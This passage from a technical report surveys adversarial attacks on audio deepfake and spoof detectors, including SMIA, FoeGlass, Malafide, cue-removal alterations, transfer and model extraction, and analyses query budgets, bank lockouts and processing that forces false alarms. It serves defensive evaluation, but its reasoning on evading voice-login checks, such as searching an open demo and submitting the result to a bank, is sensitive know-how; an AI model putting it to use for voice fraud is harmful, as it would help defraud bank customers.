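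*Spectral Masking and Interpolation Attack (SMIA)* (Kamel and Sood, 2025) extended the idea to quiet parts of the whole recording. SMIA converts a fake into a spectrogram and alters a random selection of its quiet cells, where a frequency has little energy at a given moment. Masking sets them to zero, interpolation fills them with values between those of louder cells before and after, and a hybrid mode combines the two. An optimiser chooses how quiet a cell must be to qualify and what share of the quiet cells to change. It compares settings that scored well with settings that scored badly and proposes new ones similar to those that scored well.

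The attack success rate on 650 fakes from ASVspoof 2019 was 96.3% against RawNet2, 95.0% against RawGAT-ST and 87.0% against RawPC-Darts. These are older detectors, but the fakes came from 13 generators, so the attack does not depend on traces left by any single generator.

Kamel and Sood call the changes inaudible, but they support this only with spectrograms and report no listening test. Zeroing a quiet cell may well go unnoticed, but interpolation can fill a pause with sound almost as loud as the words on either side, which a listener might hear as a smear or an echo.

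A voice login also has to recognise the customer, and changes that fool the detector can damage the match. The results for logins that combine a spoof detector with one of two speaker verifiers, X-Vectors and DeepSpeaker, vary widely:

| Source of the fakes | Verifier | With RawNet2 | With RawGAT-ST | With RawPC-Darts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019 | X-Vectors | 97% | 93% | 82% |
| ASVspoof 2019 | DeepSpeaker | 59% | 71% | 30% |
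| New clones | X-Vectors | 100% | 100% | 92.5% |
| New clones | DeepSpeaker | 93.5% | 93.5% | 66.5% |

With the new clones, SMIA succeeded 97.5% of the time against DeepSpeaker alone and 87.9% against RawPC-Darts alone. If the two checks were independent, about 86% of the attacks would have passed both, but only 66.5% did. This supports Kamel and Sood's explanation that fooling RawPC-Darts takes changes strong enough to make the voice match fail.

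The 30% result on ASVspoof fakes is harder to interpret because some of those fakes may have been poor imitations to begin with, and the study does not give the pass rate of unaltered fakes. The 100% results for new clones lack the same baseline, and detectors trained on the ASVspoof 2019 data might have missed many of those clones without any attack. Small differences in the table may be due to chance. For example, the success rate was 92.5% for passing X-Vectors and RawPC-Darts together and 87.9% for passing RawPC-Darts alone, though passing both cannot be easier.

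### When every failure has the same value

SMIA's optimiser needs a number for each attempt to compare settings. If the endpoint returns a score, the optimiser uses it. If the endpoint returns only a verdict, the optimiser records 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and the attack stops at the first success. Every value before that is 0, so the optimiser can't distinguish a setting that almost worked from one that made things worse, and it has no group of good settings to base new ones on.

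With only the verdict to go on, an attacker using SMIA therefore tries settings until one works. The attacker learns when to stop but not which setting to try next, so this is hardly a query attack in the sense defined above. Boundary-following attacks avoid this problem because they begin with a recording that passes and can compare successes with failures from the start.

Blind guessing could still succeed if enough settings work. If each setting independently had a 5% chance of fooling the detector, an attacker would need 20 attempts on average and would succeed within 100 attempts 99.4% of the time. Kamel and Sood report an average of 21.6 queries per successful attack, close to what guessing would produce at that rate. The score may have helped little, or it may have been essential against the more difficult fakes.

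The study describes the attack as effective whether the endpoint returns scores or only verdicts, but it gives no separate results for the verdict-only version. The three detectors it tested output scores. So does its one commercial target, Microsoft's Azure speaker verification, which is not a spoof detector. The success rates of 87% to 96.3% therefore come from endpoints that reveal scores. An operator that returns only verdicts should not assume the same rates, or treat the lack of verdict-only results as evidence of safety. Rerunning the attack with the scores hidden, and comparing it with randomly chosen settings, would show how much the score matters.

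### Searching over sentences

The attacks so far alter an existing recording. *FoeGlass* (Dehdashtian, Seidman and colleagues, 2026) instead varies the text given to a speech generator and sends the resulting audio to the detector unaltered. A language model writes the short texts for the generator to speak. After each attempt, it receives the detector's score along with earlier successes and failures. If the new audio is too similar to previous attempts, it also receives a request for more variety.

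Each run produced 500 clips with one generator. For comparison, the same language model wrote texts without seeing any scores. With xTTS-v2 as the generator, one detector missed 2.2% of the comparison clips and 80.7% of FoeGlass's. When the researchers gave the language model three examples from earlier attacks, the detector's miss rate on FoeGlass's clips rose to 96.3%.

The effect varied widely between detectors and generators. The same detector missed none of the comparison clips from another generator, Kokoro-82M, and FoeGlass raised the miss rate only to 0.1%, or 1.9% with the examples. A different detector missed about 4% of xTTS-v2 clips with or without the search. DF_Arena_1B, a larger model, missed 0.6% of the Kokoro comparison clips and 27.2% of the FoeGlass clips.

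Some of the improvement may come from the instructions rather than the scores. The attack's prompt specifies text that will deceive a detector and includes an example with a hesitation and an emphasised word, while the comparison prompt specifies only natural-sounding text. Many of the successful texts are small talk about dinner or weekend plans, with fillers such as "uh" and "umm". A fairer comparison would use the attack's prompt in both conditions and withhold the scores in one.

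Dehdashtian and colleagues call the clips "natural adversarial examples", a term from image recognition for unaltered inputs that a classifier gets wrong. In this report's terms, each clip is spoofed speech, because it comes straight from a generator and contains no adversarial perturbation. The search that found the clip is a query attack, because the attacker used the detector's scores to choose what to try next. Someone with only the audio file could not tell whether it came from such a search or was an ordinary fake that the detector happened to miss.

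Purification is meant to remove a perturbation, so it has nothing to remove from these clips. However, the attacker gives up control over the words. A fraudster who needs a cloned director to request a particular payment cannot use a chat about films instead, and a caller whose bank prompts for a random phrase cannot choose the text. The experiments also did not test whether the voices would match a particular person. FoeGlass is therefore better suited to finding a detector's weak spots, or to producing fakes whose exact wording doesn't matter, than to breaking into a chosen account.

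### What a bank and an open demonstration would permit

SMIA allows up to 100 trials in each of its three modes, or 300 submissions for one fake. The reported average of 21.6 is hard to reconcile with the rest of the study. The published procedure tries interpolation first, but in a separate test with X-Vectors, interpolation succeeded only 5% of the time against the RawPC-Darts detector. Most successful attacks on that detector should therefore have used all 100 interpolation trials before moving on to masking, which alone would push the overall average above 21.6. The average may count only the trials in the mode that worked.

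Kamel and Sood compare their figure with 22.3 queries for SiFDetectCracker, but Hai and colleagues report 22.3 rounds, each with a whole batch of recordings. A round took about 16 seconds, much longer than these detectors should need for one clip. Hai and colleagues mention making 200 altered versions of each test recording. If that was the batch size, the average attack needed about 4,500 queries.

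The following table shows how long each search would take at one query every two seconds.

| Attack | Answer used | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMIA, reported average | Score | 21.6 | 43 seconds |
| SMIA, maximum | Score | 300 | 10 minutes |
| FoeGlass, one run | Score | 500 | 17 minutes |
| HopSkipJump, largest test | Verdict | 5,000 | 2.8 hours |
| Occam, speaker recognition | Verdict | About 10,000 | 5.6 hours |

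A bank that locks an account after a handful of failures, as Kassis and Hengartner assume, would stop all of these searches early. With six attempts, an attacker could learn little from the answers, even if the bank returned a score. Blind guessing could still work. If each setting had a 5% chance of success, at least one of six guesses would succeed about 26% of the time, provided that the audio still passed the voice match.

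An open demonstration is much easier to search. If a vendor's website lets anyone upload a clip and shows the result as a percentage, the attacker gets a score, and without a limit on uploads even 10,000 queries would take less than a day. Rate limits would slow the search, and a service could also look for long runs of similar files.

A demonstration can also weaken the bank's lockout. If the demonstration and the bank run the same detector with the same preprocessing and threshold, an attacker can do all the searching on the demonstration and submit only the finished file to the bank. If the bank asks for a random phrase, that file is useless. However, the settings that worked on the demonstration might still work on a new clone of the right phrase, and applying them would take only seconds.

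## Attacks prepared away from the endpoint

An attacker who can make only a few submissions to the target can prepare most of the attack elsewhere. One way is to build the attack on a surrogate, a model the attacker owns, and rely on transfer, where an attack built on one model also works on another. Model extraction produces a surrogate that matches the target more closely by training it on the target's outputs. Another way, which needs no surrogate, is to strip the fake audio of cues that most detectors use.

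Extraction still takes queries, often many, but the attacker can send them weeks before the fraud, using ordinary recordings that resemble a customer's. The other two methods require no queries before the attacker submits the finished file.

### Why attacks transfer

The linear detector used as an example earlier has 64,000 weights with a magnitude of 0.001. Changing every sample by 0.005 in the right direction raises a fake's score by 0.32. An attacker who doesn't know the weights can take the directions from a surrogate. If the two models' weights have the same sign for 90% of the samples, 57,600 changes help and 6,400 hurt, so the target's score rises by

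(57,600 − 6,400) × 0.001 × 0.005 = 0.256

That raises a fake's score from 0.30 to above the threshold of 0.5. With 75% agreement, the score rises by only 0.16, so the fake fails unless the attacker doubles the size of the changes and accepts more audible noise. With 50% agreement, the surrogate is no better than random guessing.

Attacks transfer because detectors trained on the same public recordings tend to learn the same cues. Transfer is less likely when the detectors differ in training data, form of input or preprocessing. In the linear example, a service that starts its four-second window slightly later than the surrogate would multiply each change by the wrong weight.

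### Transfer between spoof detectors

The evidence on whether attacks transfer to spoof detectors is mixed, even within one research team's work. In *Practical Attacks on Voice Spoofing Countermeasures*, Kassis and Hengartner (2021) computed perturbations on surrogate models they had trained and reported success rates of up to 93.57% against combinations of a detector and a speaker verifier. In their 2023 study, they called transferability a myth and attributed the high rates in this literature to small sets of fragile detectors that ordinary noise would also have disrupted.

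To test this, they computed perturbations on LCNN, a small convolutional network, and tried them on 13 detectors, including a separately trained LCNN. They also tried random noise. For six of the detectors, the table gives the share of fakes that passed when the perturbations and the noise were each limited to 0.0035.

| Target | Input | Unaltered | Random noise | Perturbation from surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
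| LCNN | Power spectrum | 3.2% | 9.5% | 47.3% |
| AIR | Cepstral coefficients | 2.3% | 20.3% | 44.5% |
| MCG | Constant-Q spectrum | 1.9% | 18.4% | 41.1% |
| Res2Net | Constant-Q spectrum | 3.0% | 1.7% | 0.2% |
| SSNet | Raw waveform | 2.7% | 17.1% | 16.7% |
| AASIST | Raw waveform | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% |

For SSNet, the computed perturbation did no better than noise, so the 16.7% result is not really transfer. For AIR and MCG, it did more than twice as well as noise. MCG and Res2Net take the same kind of input but reacted in opposite ways, which supports the idea that resistance to noise matters. But all the perturbations came from one surrogate design, LCNN, which worked on spectra. The experiment shows that LCNN is a poor surrogate for AASIST, but not whether a network more like AASIST would be a good one.

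An attacker can also use several surrogates at once, so that the perturbation doesn't depend on the quirks of any single model. Farooq, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Audio Deepfake Detection*, trained a generator of altered fakes against a group of detectors for this reason. The survey by Kamel and colleagues lists QFA2SR, a 2023 attack on speaker recognition that used a group of surrogates and no queries to the target. It succeeded up to 89.3% of the time against commercial services, including Microsoft's Azure. Transfer can therefore work on commercial audio models, but these services identify speakers, so the figure doesn't measure success against spoof detectors.

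### Malafide, a reusable filter

Most perturbations are specific to one recording. *Malafide* (Panariello, Ge and colleagues, 2023) instead introduced a fixed, learned filter that an attacker can apply to any fake from a given voice generator. The filter replaces each sample with a weighted sum of the samples around it, strengthening some frequencies and weakening others, like an equaliser. Because it changes every part of the recording in the same way, it still works if the target crops the recording differently.

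For each of 13 generators in ASVspoof 2019, they looked for the filter *m* that maximises

*s*(*v*₁ ∗ *m*) + *s*(*v*₂ ∗ *m*) + …

where *v*₁, *v*₂, … are fakes from that generator, ∗ means applying the filter, and *s* is the surrogate's score. They held the filter's central weight at 1 to preserve the voice. They learned the filters on half of the recordings and tested them on the other half.

The table gives the highest equal error rate across the seven filter lengths tested. The self-supervised detector is the wav2vec 2.0 design described earlier, with a front end pretrained on unlabelled speech.

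| Filter learned on | AASIST | RawNet2 | Self-supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.7% | 3.3% | 1.0% |
| AASIST | 13.9% | 23.9% | 3.6% |
| RawNet2 | 2.4% | 22.0% | 1.8% |
| Self-supervised | 0.2% | 12.0% | 12.3% |

Filters learned on AASIST worked at least as well on RawNet2 as filters learned on RawNet2 itself, but the RawNet2 filters barely affected AASIST. The self-supervised detector resisted filters learned on either of the other two.

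These figures overstate what an attacker could achieve, because the attacker could not know which filter length works best against a hidden target. The most effective filter against AASIST had 513 weights. Filters of that length raised RawNet2's error rate to 11.2% but lowered the self-supervised detector's to 0.2%, making the filtered fakes easier for it to catch than unfiltered ones.

Schäfer and Ludwig (2025), in *When Voices Deceive*, retested Malafide on four detectors and looked at which kind of error increased. Two older designs, LCNN and SpecRNet, accepted filtered fakes. RawNet3 and a wav2vec 2.0 detector still caught them, but flagged genuine speech as fake, which doesn't help a fraudster log in. The equal error rate alone would not have shown which kind of error increased.

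Attacks can also transfer to self-supervised detectors. In *Escaping the Linearity Trap*, Liao, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied detectors of fake singing that start from pretrained speech models. They argue that ordinary attacks follow the surrogate's steepest gradient, which mostly reflects what that one model learned in fine-tuning. Their attack instead moves the recording towards the original pretrained model's representation of natural singing, which related detectors are more likely to share. It succeeded 89.36% of the time on average without access to the targets, at least 13 percentage points more often than earlier methods. Speech may behave differently from singing, but the result suggests that self-supervised detectors resisted Malafide partly because its simple filter was limited.

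### Waveform and spectrum attacks built on AASIST

*Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Deepfake Audio Detectors and Vocoder Fingerprint Detectors* (June 2026) reports much stronger transfer, but to models that do a different task. Each attack used one perturbation, trained on AASIST and added to the waveform or spectrum of every fake. The other three targets identify the vocoder, the component of a speech generator that produces the final waveform, rather than separating fakes from genuine speech.

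The AASIST column below gives the share of fakes that AASIST accepted as genuine. The next three columns give the share for which the model failed to identify the correct vocoder.

| Attack | AASIST | ResNet | LCNN | BiLSTM | Speech level above perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waveform, Carlini–Wagner | 83.6% | 100% | 100% | 77.4% | 24 decibels |
| Waveform, projected gradient descent | 34.5% | 98.0% | 100% | 35.5% | 33 decibels |
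| Waveform, fast gradient sign | 0% | 75.3% | 100% | 74.8% | 3 decibels |
| Spectrum, projected gradient descent | 39.5% | 100% | 3.8% | 0% | 11 decibels |
| Spectrum, Carlini–Wagner | 6.2% | 3.0% | 4.3% | 0.6% | 50 decibels |

A model that attributes a fake to the wrong vocoder still classifies it as synthetic, so a 100% in those columns does not mean that any fake passed as genuine. Only the AASIST figures measure evasion, and the attacker had full access to that model.

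The waveform attacks disrupted more of the vocoder models than the spectrum attacks did, but the study did not include a comparison with random noise. That comparison matters for the fast gradient sign attack, which never fooled AASIST, the model it was computed on, but caused widespread errors in the other three. Its perturbation was nearly as loud as the speech, so random noise might have done the same. The waveform version of projected gradient descent, at 33 decibels below the speech, is better evidence that a quiet change can spoil attribution. This matters to an investigator tracing a fake to its generator, but it is weak evidence about whether the fake would pass a detector.

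### Copying the target

An attacker can extract a linear detector that returns exact scores by solving linear equations. Each query gives one equation for the 64,000 weights and a constant, so 64,001 suitable recordings determine the whole model. An attacker who sees only verdicts needs many more recordings.

A public front end can reduce the number of scores an attacker needs to copy a detector. Suppose a service runs a public speech model unchanged, averages its 1,024 outputs over the recording and trains only a linear final layer. An attacker with the same speech model would need 1,025 exact scores to work out that layer. Real detectors usually have a more complicated final stage, and developers often fine-tune the front end too, so an attacker would have to train an approximate copy. The copy's scores only have to change roughly as the target's do when the attacker alters a fake.

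Hai and colleagues published SiFMimicEvader in 2025 as a successor to SiFDetectCracker. According to Kamel and colleagues, it trains a "mimic" detector to approximate the target's behaviour, then uses the mimic to work out changes to background noise and silence. It succeeded more than 90% of the time against RawNet2 and AASIST, but they warn that the rate may fall if the target's architecture is very different from the mimic's. They do not give the number of queries needed to train the mimic, so an operator cannot judge from their account whether a query limit could stop the attack.

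Membership inference also starts with queries, but it aims to find out whether a particular recording was in the training data. Models often score their training examples more confidently than similar recordings outside the training set, and the attacker looks for that difference. If a bank trained its detector on customers' calls, the attack could reveal that a certain person is a customer. It does not get a fake past the detector, but learning which public dataset a vendor used would help an attacker train a better surrogate.

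Very little of the evidence on either attack concerns spoof detectors. Of the nine attacks that Kamel and colleagues list under adversarial spoofing, only SiFMimicEvader trains a copy of its target, and none involves membership inference. Their search terms included neither attack, so they may have missed some studies. Work on other models gives operators reason to treat both attacks as plausible, but there is no reliable estimate of the resources they would require against a spoof detector.

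### Removing cues that detectors share

Kassis and Hengartner's 2023 attack uses no surrogate of the detector. It targets the bank login described earlier, which requires a random phrase and returns only a verdict, and the attacker gets three or six attempts. The attacker clones the victim's voice saying the phrase, then applies seven alterations that take about four seconds in total.

The alterations target differences between synthetic speech and a microphone recording. Some replace the silence at the start and end with silence from a genuine recording, shorten unnaturally empty pauses, add a faint echo, or replace the synthesiser's residual noise with more natural noise. Two others strengthen the middle frequencies, where Kassis and Hengartner expected detectors to be less accurate. The last uses a speaker verifier the attacker owns to bring the voice closer to the victim's.

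Researchers tested 474 fake clips from 13 generators on 14 detectors, choosing clips that sounded convincing to them. Before the clips were altered, no detector accepted more than about 4% of them. Afterwards, the share accepted ranged from 11.6% for the wav2vec 2.0 detector to 65.8% for MCG, with AASIST at 24.9%.

The wav2vec 2.0 result is probably the fairest test of the attack, because Kassis and Hengartner added that detector only for the final experiments. They had chosen the alterations and settings by experiment, which may have tailored the attack to the detectors they were testing at the time. The wav2vec 2.0 detector's pass rate still rose sixfold, from 1.9%, so it does share cues with the others, but the attack failed almost nine times out of ten.

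The alterations were audible. In 50% of their answers, the 20 people in a listening test judged that an altered clone and a genuine recording of the victim came from different speakers, compared with 30% for unaltered clones and 18% for two genuine recordings of the same person.

A defender who knows about a cue can train against it. Luong, Truong and colleagues (2024) doubled the error rate of the best detector of the time by making fakes sound as if recorded in a room (*Room Impulse Responses help attackers to evade Deep Fake Detection*). Adding simulated room echo to the training data greatly reduced this effect and also lowered the detector's equal error rate on the original deepfake test from 2.58% to 2.13%.

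### From one attempt to six

The headline result of the 2023 study is a success rate of up to 99% within six attempts. It is a calculation from single attempts. Kassis and Hengartner counted the fakes that passed both a detector and a speaker verifier, then multiplied that share by 0.86, the average success rate against two commercial speech recognisers on 25 clips. If the result is *p*, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

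1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Cumulative success is the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds, and it grows quickly with the number of attempts. If each independent attempt has a 15% chance of success, the cumulative chance over six attempts is 1 − 0.85⁶, or 62%.

Kamel and Sood criticise this measure as uninformative and say that the attack's success fell to 15.55% against RawPC-Darts combined with Amazon's Voice ID. That figure and the 99% come from the same table in the 2023 study, and both are for six attempts. They differ because the detectors and verifiers differ. Reversing the formula gives the single-attempt rates below.

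| Detector and verifier | One attempt | Six independent attempts |
|---|---|---|
| MCG, x-vector | 56.6% | 99.33% |
| AASIST, x-vector | 21.4% | 76.43% |
| wav2vec 2.0, x-vector | 8.9% | 42.78% |
| RawPC-Darts, Voice ID | 2.8% | 15.55% |
| LCNN, Voice ID | 1.7% | 9.55% |

Kassis and Hengartner give 15.55% as the lowest rate in their text, but their table has three lower ones, including the last row here. That row also shows how much a second check can help. LCNN alone accepted 17.9% of the altered fakes and Voice ID alone accepted 65.3%, so about 12% would have passed both if the two results were unrelated. Only about 2% passed both, before the allowance for speech recognition. Voice ID had no spoof detector at the time. Amazon added one after the researchers reported their findings, but the researchers did not test it.

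The cumulative figures may be too high, because the attempts may not be independent. If an attack with a 15% success rate always works for 15% of victims and never for the rest, six attempts would still succeed only 15% of the time. Kassis and Hengartner assume independence because an attacker can switch generators or use different recordings of the victim, but they did not run sequences of six attempts. The true success rate over six attempts is therefore probably between 57% and 99% for MCG with the x-vector verifier, and between 3% and 16% for RawPC-Darts with Voice ID.

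### Over the telephone

The same study sent the 474 altered fakes through real phone calls to an Amazon call-centre system and ran the recordings through eight detectors that worked on telephone audio. The wav2vec 2.0 detector accepted 6.03% of them, compared with 1.52% of the unaltered fakes. The other seven accepted between 22% and 57%.

These are pass rates for one attempt against the detector, without the verifier or the random phrase. The call removed everything above 4 kHz and compressed the rest, which roughly halved the attack's success rate against the wav2vec 2.0 detector. However, AASIST accepted slightly more altered fakes over the phone (26.5%) than in the direct test (24.9%), so a phone line is not a reliable defence.

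Kamel and Sood also object that the banking-app version of the attack needs a rooted phone, one whose owner has bypassed its restrictions, to replace the microphone's input with other audio. Many banking apps try to block such phones. The objection does not apply to attacks over phone calls, which an attacker can place from a computer, or to an HTTP endpoint that accepts audio files.

### Whether secrecy is enough

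A service that keeps its parameters private, returns only verdicts and locks accounts after a few failures gives attackers no access to the model's gradients or scores and prevents them from making many queries. An operator might argue that nobody can practically evade such a service, because altering a fake successfully requires gradients, scores or a large number of queries.

An attacker who can't get the served model's gradients can use those of a surrogate model instead. Malafide's filters carried over from AASIST to RawNet2. Perturbations computed on one LCNN often worked on another but had almost no effect on AASIST, so gradients from the wrong surrogate can be useless. Keeping the architecture and training data secret makes it harder to choose a good surrogate, though a vendor that builds on a popular public model leaves the attacker fewer candidates to try.

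Attackers don't need scores or a long series of queries. Kassis and Hengartner's alterations don't rely on the target's responses, and they raised the pass rate against every detector in the study. Model extraction does need queries, but a lockout at the bank won't limit them if the vendor sells access to the same detector elsewhere.

Secrecy makes attacks less successful, but it does not make evasion impractical. With full access to AASIST, Kayhan and Yan got 94% of their altered fakes past it. Without access, Kassis and Hengartner got 24.9% past it using shared cues and 2.3% using LCNN's gradients. The two studies used different fakes and limits, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is large.

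Whether the remaining risk is acceptable depends on how many accounts an attacker can try. If 3% of attempts succeed, roughly the rate for the wav2vec 2.0 detector with Voice ID, one attempt on each of 1,000 accounts would open about 30, and a lockout after six failures would never trigger. The attacker would have to clone each customer's voice, which is difficult but not impossible.

These rates come from detectors published by 2022, and the experiments did not test the systems that now lead the benchmarks. Newer detectors may rely less on silence and recording noise, or may share other cues. Kassis and Hengartner released their code, so an operator can run the alterations against its own detector and measure the pass rate instead of assuming that secrecy will keep it low.

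## Everyday processing and genuine speech judged fake

Kassis and Hengartner's alterations were mostly ordinary signal processing, such as adding a faint echo or boosting some frequencies. Genuine speech goes through similar processing every day. A messaging app compresses a voice note, a room adds reverberation, and a phone network loses packets, the small units in which it sends audio. These changes can raise or lower a detector's score even without any attempt at deception.

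### The same operation by accident and on purpose

*A Comparative Study on Proactive and Passive Detection of Deepfake Speech* (2025) separates transmission effects from manipulations meant to flip the verdict, but background noise can be either. Echo can also be accidental or deliberate. A customer may be calling from a tiled bathroom, or an attacker may have tried twenty simulated rooms and submitted the version that moved the score most.

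Intent changes the odds that audio processing will flip a detector's verdict. If one combination of operations in 500 does so, a caller whose phone and room apply one at random will rarely hit it, but someone who can test 500 combinations will probably find one that works.

The limits on perturbation size used for white-box attacks cover neither case. Halving the volume of a recording that peaks at 0.5 changes its loudest sample by 0.25, which is 50 times Kayhan and Yan's limit of 0.005, but the words and the voice stay the same. Delaying a 1,000 Hz tone by half a millisecond inverts its waveform, so some samples change by twice the tone's amplitude, but nobody would notice. Playing a recording 5% faster changes the number of samples, so the two versions can't be compared sample by sample. A detector that withstands every change of up to 0.005 could still fail on any of these.

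A limit on audible damage does not work either. *Measuring the Robustness of Audio Deepfake Detection under Real-World Corruption* (2025) found that EnCodec, a compression method, kept speech sounding good but made detection substantially worse. A useful test has to list the operations and their settings and check that the words and the speaker are still recognisable afterwards.

### Codecs and channels

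EnCodec is a neural codec, which compresses sound with a trained network. Many recent speech generators use a neural codec's decoder to produce their final waveform, so the decoder's traces can appear in both fake speech and compressed recordings of real people.

Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Audio Codec for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, measured whether each codec makes genuine speech look fake or makes fakes look genuine. They compared compressed genuine speech with uncompressed fakes, where a high equal error rate means that the codec makes genuine speech look fake. They also compared uncompressed genuine speech with compressed fakes, where a high rate means that it makes fakes look genuine. With AASIST as the detector, the codecs EnCodec and DAC mainly made genuine speech look fake at low bitrates, while X-Codec mainly made fakes look genuine. When DAC compressed both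 classes to an extremely low 0.5 kilobits per second, AASIST's equal error rate reached 63.47%.

Some training methods make false alarms more likely. Many codec-based generators are proprietary, so developers often pass genuine speech through a codec and label the result fake. A detector trained this way can learn that codec traces mean "fake". Abdullah, Khan and Malik (2026), in *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection*, found that one such detector had an equal error rate of 1.01% on one dataset. Compressing the audio with each of seven neural codecs raised the rate to an average of 51.2%, about the level of guessing.

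They conclude that neural codecs do far more damage than conventional ones such as MP3, but their results are less clear-cut. On ASVspoof 2019, AASIST's error rate averaged 7.54% with neural codecs and was 13.13% with conventional codecs at 12 kilobits per second. A very low bitrate can evidently matter as much as the type of codec.

Telephone channels cause similar trouble for detectors that were not trained on them. The model in *Clustering-Free End-to-End Spoof Diarization with Encoder-Decoder Attractors* (2026) had an equal error rate of 3.97% without a codec and 41.85% over GSM, an older mobile phone codec. Its training data contained no codec or channel effects. By contrast, the detector in *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026) stayed between 2.88% and 3.49% in ten of ASVspoof 5's codec conditions and reached 4.48% in the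 most compressed one. Its error rate depended more on the voice generator than on the codec.

The best commercial result is much better still. In *Benchmarking Neural Defend ARCAS 290M*, Selvarajan, Verma and colleagues (2026) sent the whole ASVspoof 5 evaluation set to their company's HTTP endpoint. At the normal threshold, the endpoint flagged 219 of 138,688 genuine clips (0.16%) as fake, and no single codec or channel accounted for most of them.

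Those clips, however, come from people reading audiobooks. Kwok and colleagues point out that many test sets contain only one style of genuine speech, often clean reading. Real recordings can sound very different. *Five Real-World Failures Expose Need for Effective Detection of AI-Generated Media* (anlen, 2025) describes a case from Sudan in which detection tools could not assess a leaked walkie-talkie transmission because their training data contained no walkie-talkie audio.

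### The RADAR Challenge

A public contest in spring 2026 tested detectors on longer chains of processing. *RADAR Challenge 2026* (Luong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluation set of 50,000 genuine and 52,726 fake clips in English, Mandarin, Japanese and Vietnamese, including two regional varieties. The fakes came from ten text-to-speech systems. Each clip went through a fixed sequence of possible steps, each with its own probability, such as 75% for trimming silence, 50% for compression with Opus, MP3 or AAC, 20% for reverberation and 10% for simulated dropouts.

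The best team had an equal error rate of 5.10%. At the threshold that gives this rate, its detector would flag about 2,550 of the genuine clips as fake. The organisers' baseline, a public wav2vec 2.0 detector trained on ASVspoof 2019, had an equal error rate of 42.6%. The development round used English speech with milder processing, and the leading team's rate rose from 1.27% in that round to 5.67% in the final.

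It is unclear how much of the error came from processing, because the languages and generators also changed between rounds and the organisers have not published results for each condition. They acknowledge that severe processing can give genuine speech some of the characteristics of a fake, but they labelled every processed recording of a person bona fide. That is the right rule for a bank, because a customer calling on a bad line is still genuine.

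The organisers chose the processing at random, without looking at any detector's scores. RADAR therefore measures error rates under changes that are close to accidental, not under the worst combination someone could find by searching.

### Forcing a false alarm

The attacks in earlier sections make a fake pass as genuine. An attacker can also have the opposite goal, a forced false alarm. They start with a genuine recording *g* that the detector accepts, so *s*(*g*) ≥ τ, and look for processing *T* such that

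*s*(*T*(*g*)) < τ

while the words and the voice remain recognisable.

Judging genuine speech fake most clearly benefits someone like a politician caught on tape, who can already call the recording fake, an advantage known as the liar's dividend. anlen describes a vice-presidential candidate in Ghana who dismissed a video of himself as a deepfake, although it showed a large crowd from several camera angles. In court, the claim alone may not be enough. *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* (Brown, 2026) describes *State v. Amyda*, in which the Iowa Supreme Court upheld the use of a video because the defence had offered no evidence that anyone had manipulated that recording. A detector's "fake" verdict would at least look like such evidence. The person in the recording usually can't alter the copy that a court or newsroom holds, but can circulate a processed copy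 and publish the detector's verdict on that one.

Other attackers may want to block real customers or exhaust the staff who handle alarms. An attacker hardly needs audio processing to lock one customer out of a bank, since failing the login several times with any voice may be enough. Overloading reviewers is more plausible. Müller, Kawa and colleagues (2025) warn in *DeePen* that even obviously distorted audio could flood reviewers with false alarms until they stop trusting the detector, as people do with an antivirus program that raises too many alerts.

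### The Proteus search

Resemble AI, which sells both synthetic voices and a detector, built a tool called Proteus to search for processing that flips its own detector's verdict. Müller, Bukkapatnam and Ahmed (2026), in *Proteus*, describe a library of 35 operations, including codecs, noise, reverberation and simulated internet calls, with about 110 variants in all. The search works as follows:

1. Apply each variant to a recording and measure how far the detector's score moves.
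2. Keep the variants that move it most, in either direction.
3. Add a second operation to each of these, then a third, and measure again.

Before sending a processed recording to the detector, Proteus checks that it is still usable. A speech recogniser transcribes the recording before and after processing, and the word error rate between the two transcripts must stay below 15%. A speaker model must also give the two versions a similarity above 0.80.

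The June 2026 experiment used four genuine and four fake clips. Of 17,405 candidate chains of two or three operations, 4,847 passed the usability check. This amounts to roughly 600 queries per clip, which an open demonstration without an upload limit would allow.

Resemble's scores run from 0 for genuine to 1 for fake, the opposite direction to ASVspoof's. The table shows how far some of the chains moved a genuine recording's score towards 1.

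| Operations, in order | Shift at each step | Total shift |
|---|---|---|
| Reverberation, Opus compression | 0.78, 0.21 | 0.99 |
| Echo, packet loss | 0.77, 0.15 | 0.93 |
| Room simulation, MP3, noise gating | 0.39, 0.33, 0.24 | 0.96 |
| Room simulation, automatic volume control, MP3 | 0.16, 0.13, 0.51 | 0.79 |

The first chain moved a score across almost the entire scale with two effects present in any voice note recorded in an echoing room. Müller, Bukkapatnam and Ahmed also argue that automatic volume control made the recording susceptible to the large MP3 effect in the last row. They do not report the same chain without the volume control, so MP3 compression might have had that effect anyway.

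The 100 processing chains with the largest shifts all made genuine speech look fake. The researchers suggest that processing leaves glitches similar to those of early speech synthesisers. But there were only four genuine clips, so most of the 100 could come from one or two recordings that were unusually sensitive to processing.

The ranking also gives little evidence of whether any fakes passed as genuine. A fake whose score fell from 0.95 to 0.40 would pass at a threshold of 0.5, but its shift of 0.55 might be too small for the top 100. The result shows that the scores of genuine clips moved furthest, but without the number of verdicts that changed in each direction, it doesn't show that the fakes were still detected.

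### Other detectors err in both directions

*DeePen*, an earlier study with the same lead researcher, tested commercial detectors from unnamed vendors. It applied 17 operations to up to 200 genuine and 200 fake clips from each of two datasets. The table below shows results for the dataset with the newer generators. In each cell, the first figure is the share of genuine clips the detector accepted, and the second is the share of fakes it caught.

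| Operation | System I | System II | System III |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% / 94% | 100% / 99% | 82% / 100% |
| Time stretch | 45% / 69% | 6% / 100% | 2% / 100% |
| Echo | 42% / 98% | 96% / 90% | 2% / 99% |
| MP3 compression | 97% / 93% | 87% / 98% | 44% / 100% |
| Background music | 98% / 59% | 90% / 83% | 86% / 54% |
| High-pass filter | 97% / 13% | 91% / 81% | 60% / 48% |

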